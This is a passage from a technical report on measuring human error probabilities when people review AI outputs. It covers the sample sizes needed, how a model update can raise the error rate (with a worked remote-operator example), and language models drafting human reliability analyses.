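*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the kind of experiment required. It compared people who checked court cases with and without an AI assistant, in a sample of 204. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved time, and the results distinguish correct rejections from correct acceptances. An analyst could use such data to derive a human error probability (HEP) for each condition, but these HEPs would apply only to that assistant and those legal requirements. An HEP for reviewing an agent's code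 would require a separate experiment.

The sample also has to contain enough wrong outputs. If reviewers miss 20 of 200 wrong outputs, the measured HEP is 0.10, with a 95% range of about 0.06 to 0.14. When only 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewers must check 4,000 outputs to see 200 wrong ones. Planting errors is quicker, but people may find planted errors easier to spot than real ones, so some of the sample should come from ordinary work.

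Even a careful measurement of reviewers' accuracy may leave a manager unsure what share of cases to send for review. GPT-5.4's arrangement would send 147 of the 375 test cases to people. If reviewers got 90% of those right, the 95% range for their true success rate would be about 85% to 95%. In the table, that range corresponds to review shares from 29% to 50%.

### How a model update can invalidate the result

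An update can change the HEP even if the reviewers work exactly as before. Suppose that a fleet's cars send 1,000 questions a day to remote workers, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The workers get 0.5% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones wrong:

(900 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.0145.

An update then lets the cars handle 800 of the easy questions themselves. The workers now receive 100 of each kind:

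(100 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.0525.

The HEP has more than tripled, although wrong answers have fallen from 14.5 to 10.5 a day. A company that kept using the old HEP would expect about three errors a day. An update could also change the questions or make the software's mistakes more convincing, which would change the error rate on each kind of case. Correa-Jullian and colleagues add that updates may change who does which task and whether existing procedures still fit the task.

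Chatrath and colleagues have a sensible rule for this problem. If only an assumption changes, such as the target or the cost of review, an organisation can recalculate from its saved results. After any material change to the agent, its tools or the type of cases, it must run the agent again and test the whole arrangement on new cases. The same rule should apply to an HEP for the reviewers, who may not catch a new model's errors as well as they caught the old one's.

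This can be hard to do in time. If reviewers check 1,000 outputs a month and 5% are wrong, they see 50 errors a month and need four months to see 200. If the developer updates the model every month, those 200 errors come from four different models. This supports Skogstad and colleagues' concern about outdated analyses, though the problem is much smaller for a model that is updated only occasionally. A company could also run a short test with planted errors after each update. If reviewers used to miss 10% of them and now miss 15 out of 50, the old HEP is almost certainly wrong, but 50 cases are too few to estimate the new one precisely.

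### Language models that assist analysts

Language models could speed up HRA by summarising documents, breaking tasks into steps and drafting explanations, but they also make errors. Hildebrandt (2026) warns in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* that a model may invent details of a plant, assume that a procedure contains a step it has never seen, or rate a PSF by the everyday meaning of its name. Polished writing can hide the lack of evidence. He proposes making the model work through IDHEAS-ECA one step at a time, cite an approved document for each claim about the plant, and mark anything it can't support. He also recommends test cases in which a page of the procedure is missing and the model should report the gap. He illustrates these controls with a leaking steam generator tube but doesn't compare the results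 with those of human analysts or with real crews. There is also no well-tested HEP for reviewing AI output, which is what an analyst does when approving the model's draft.
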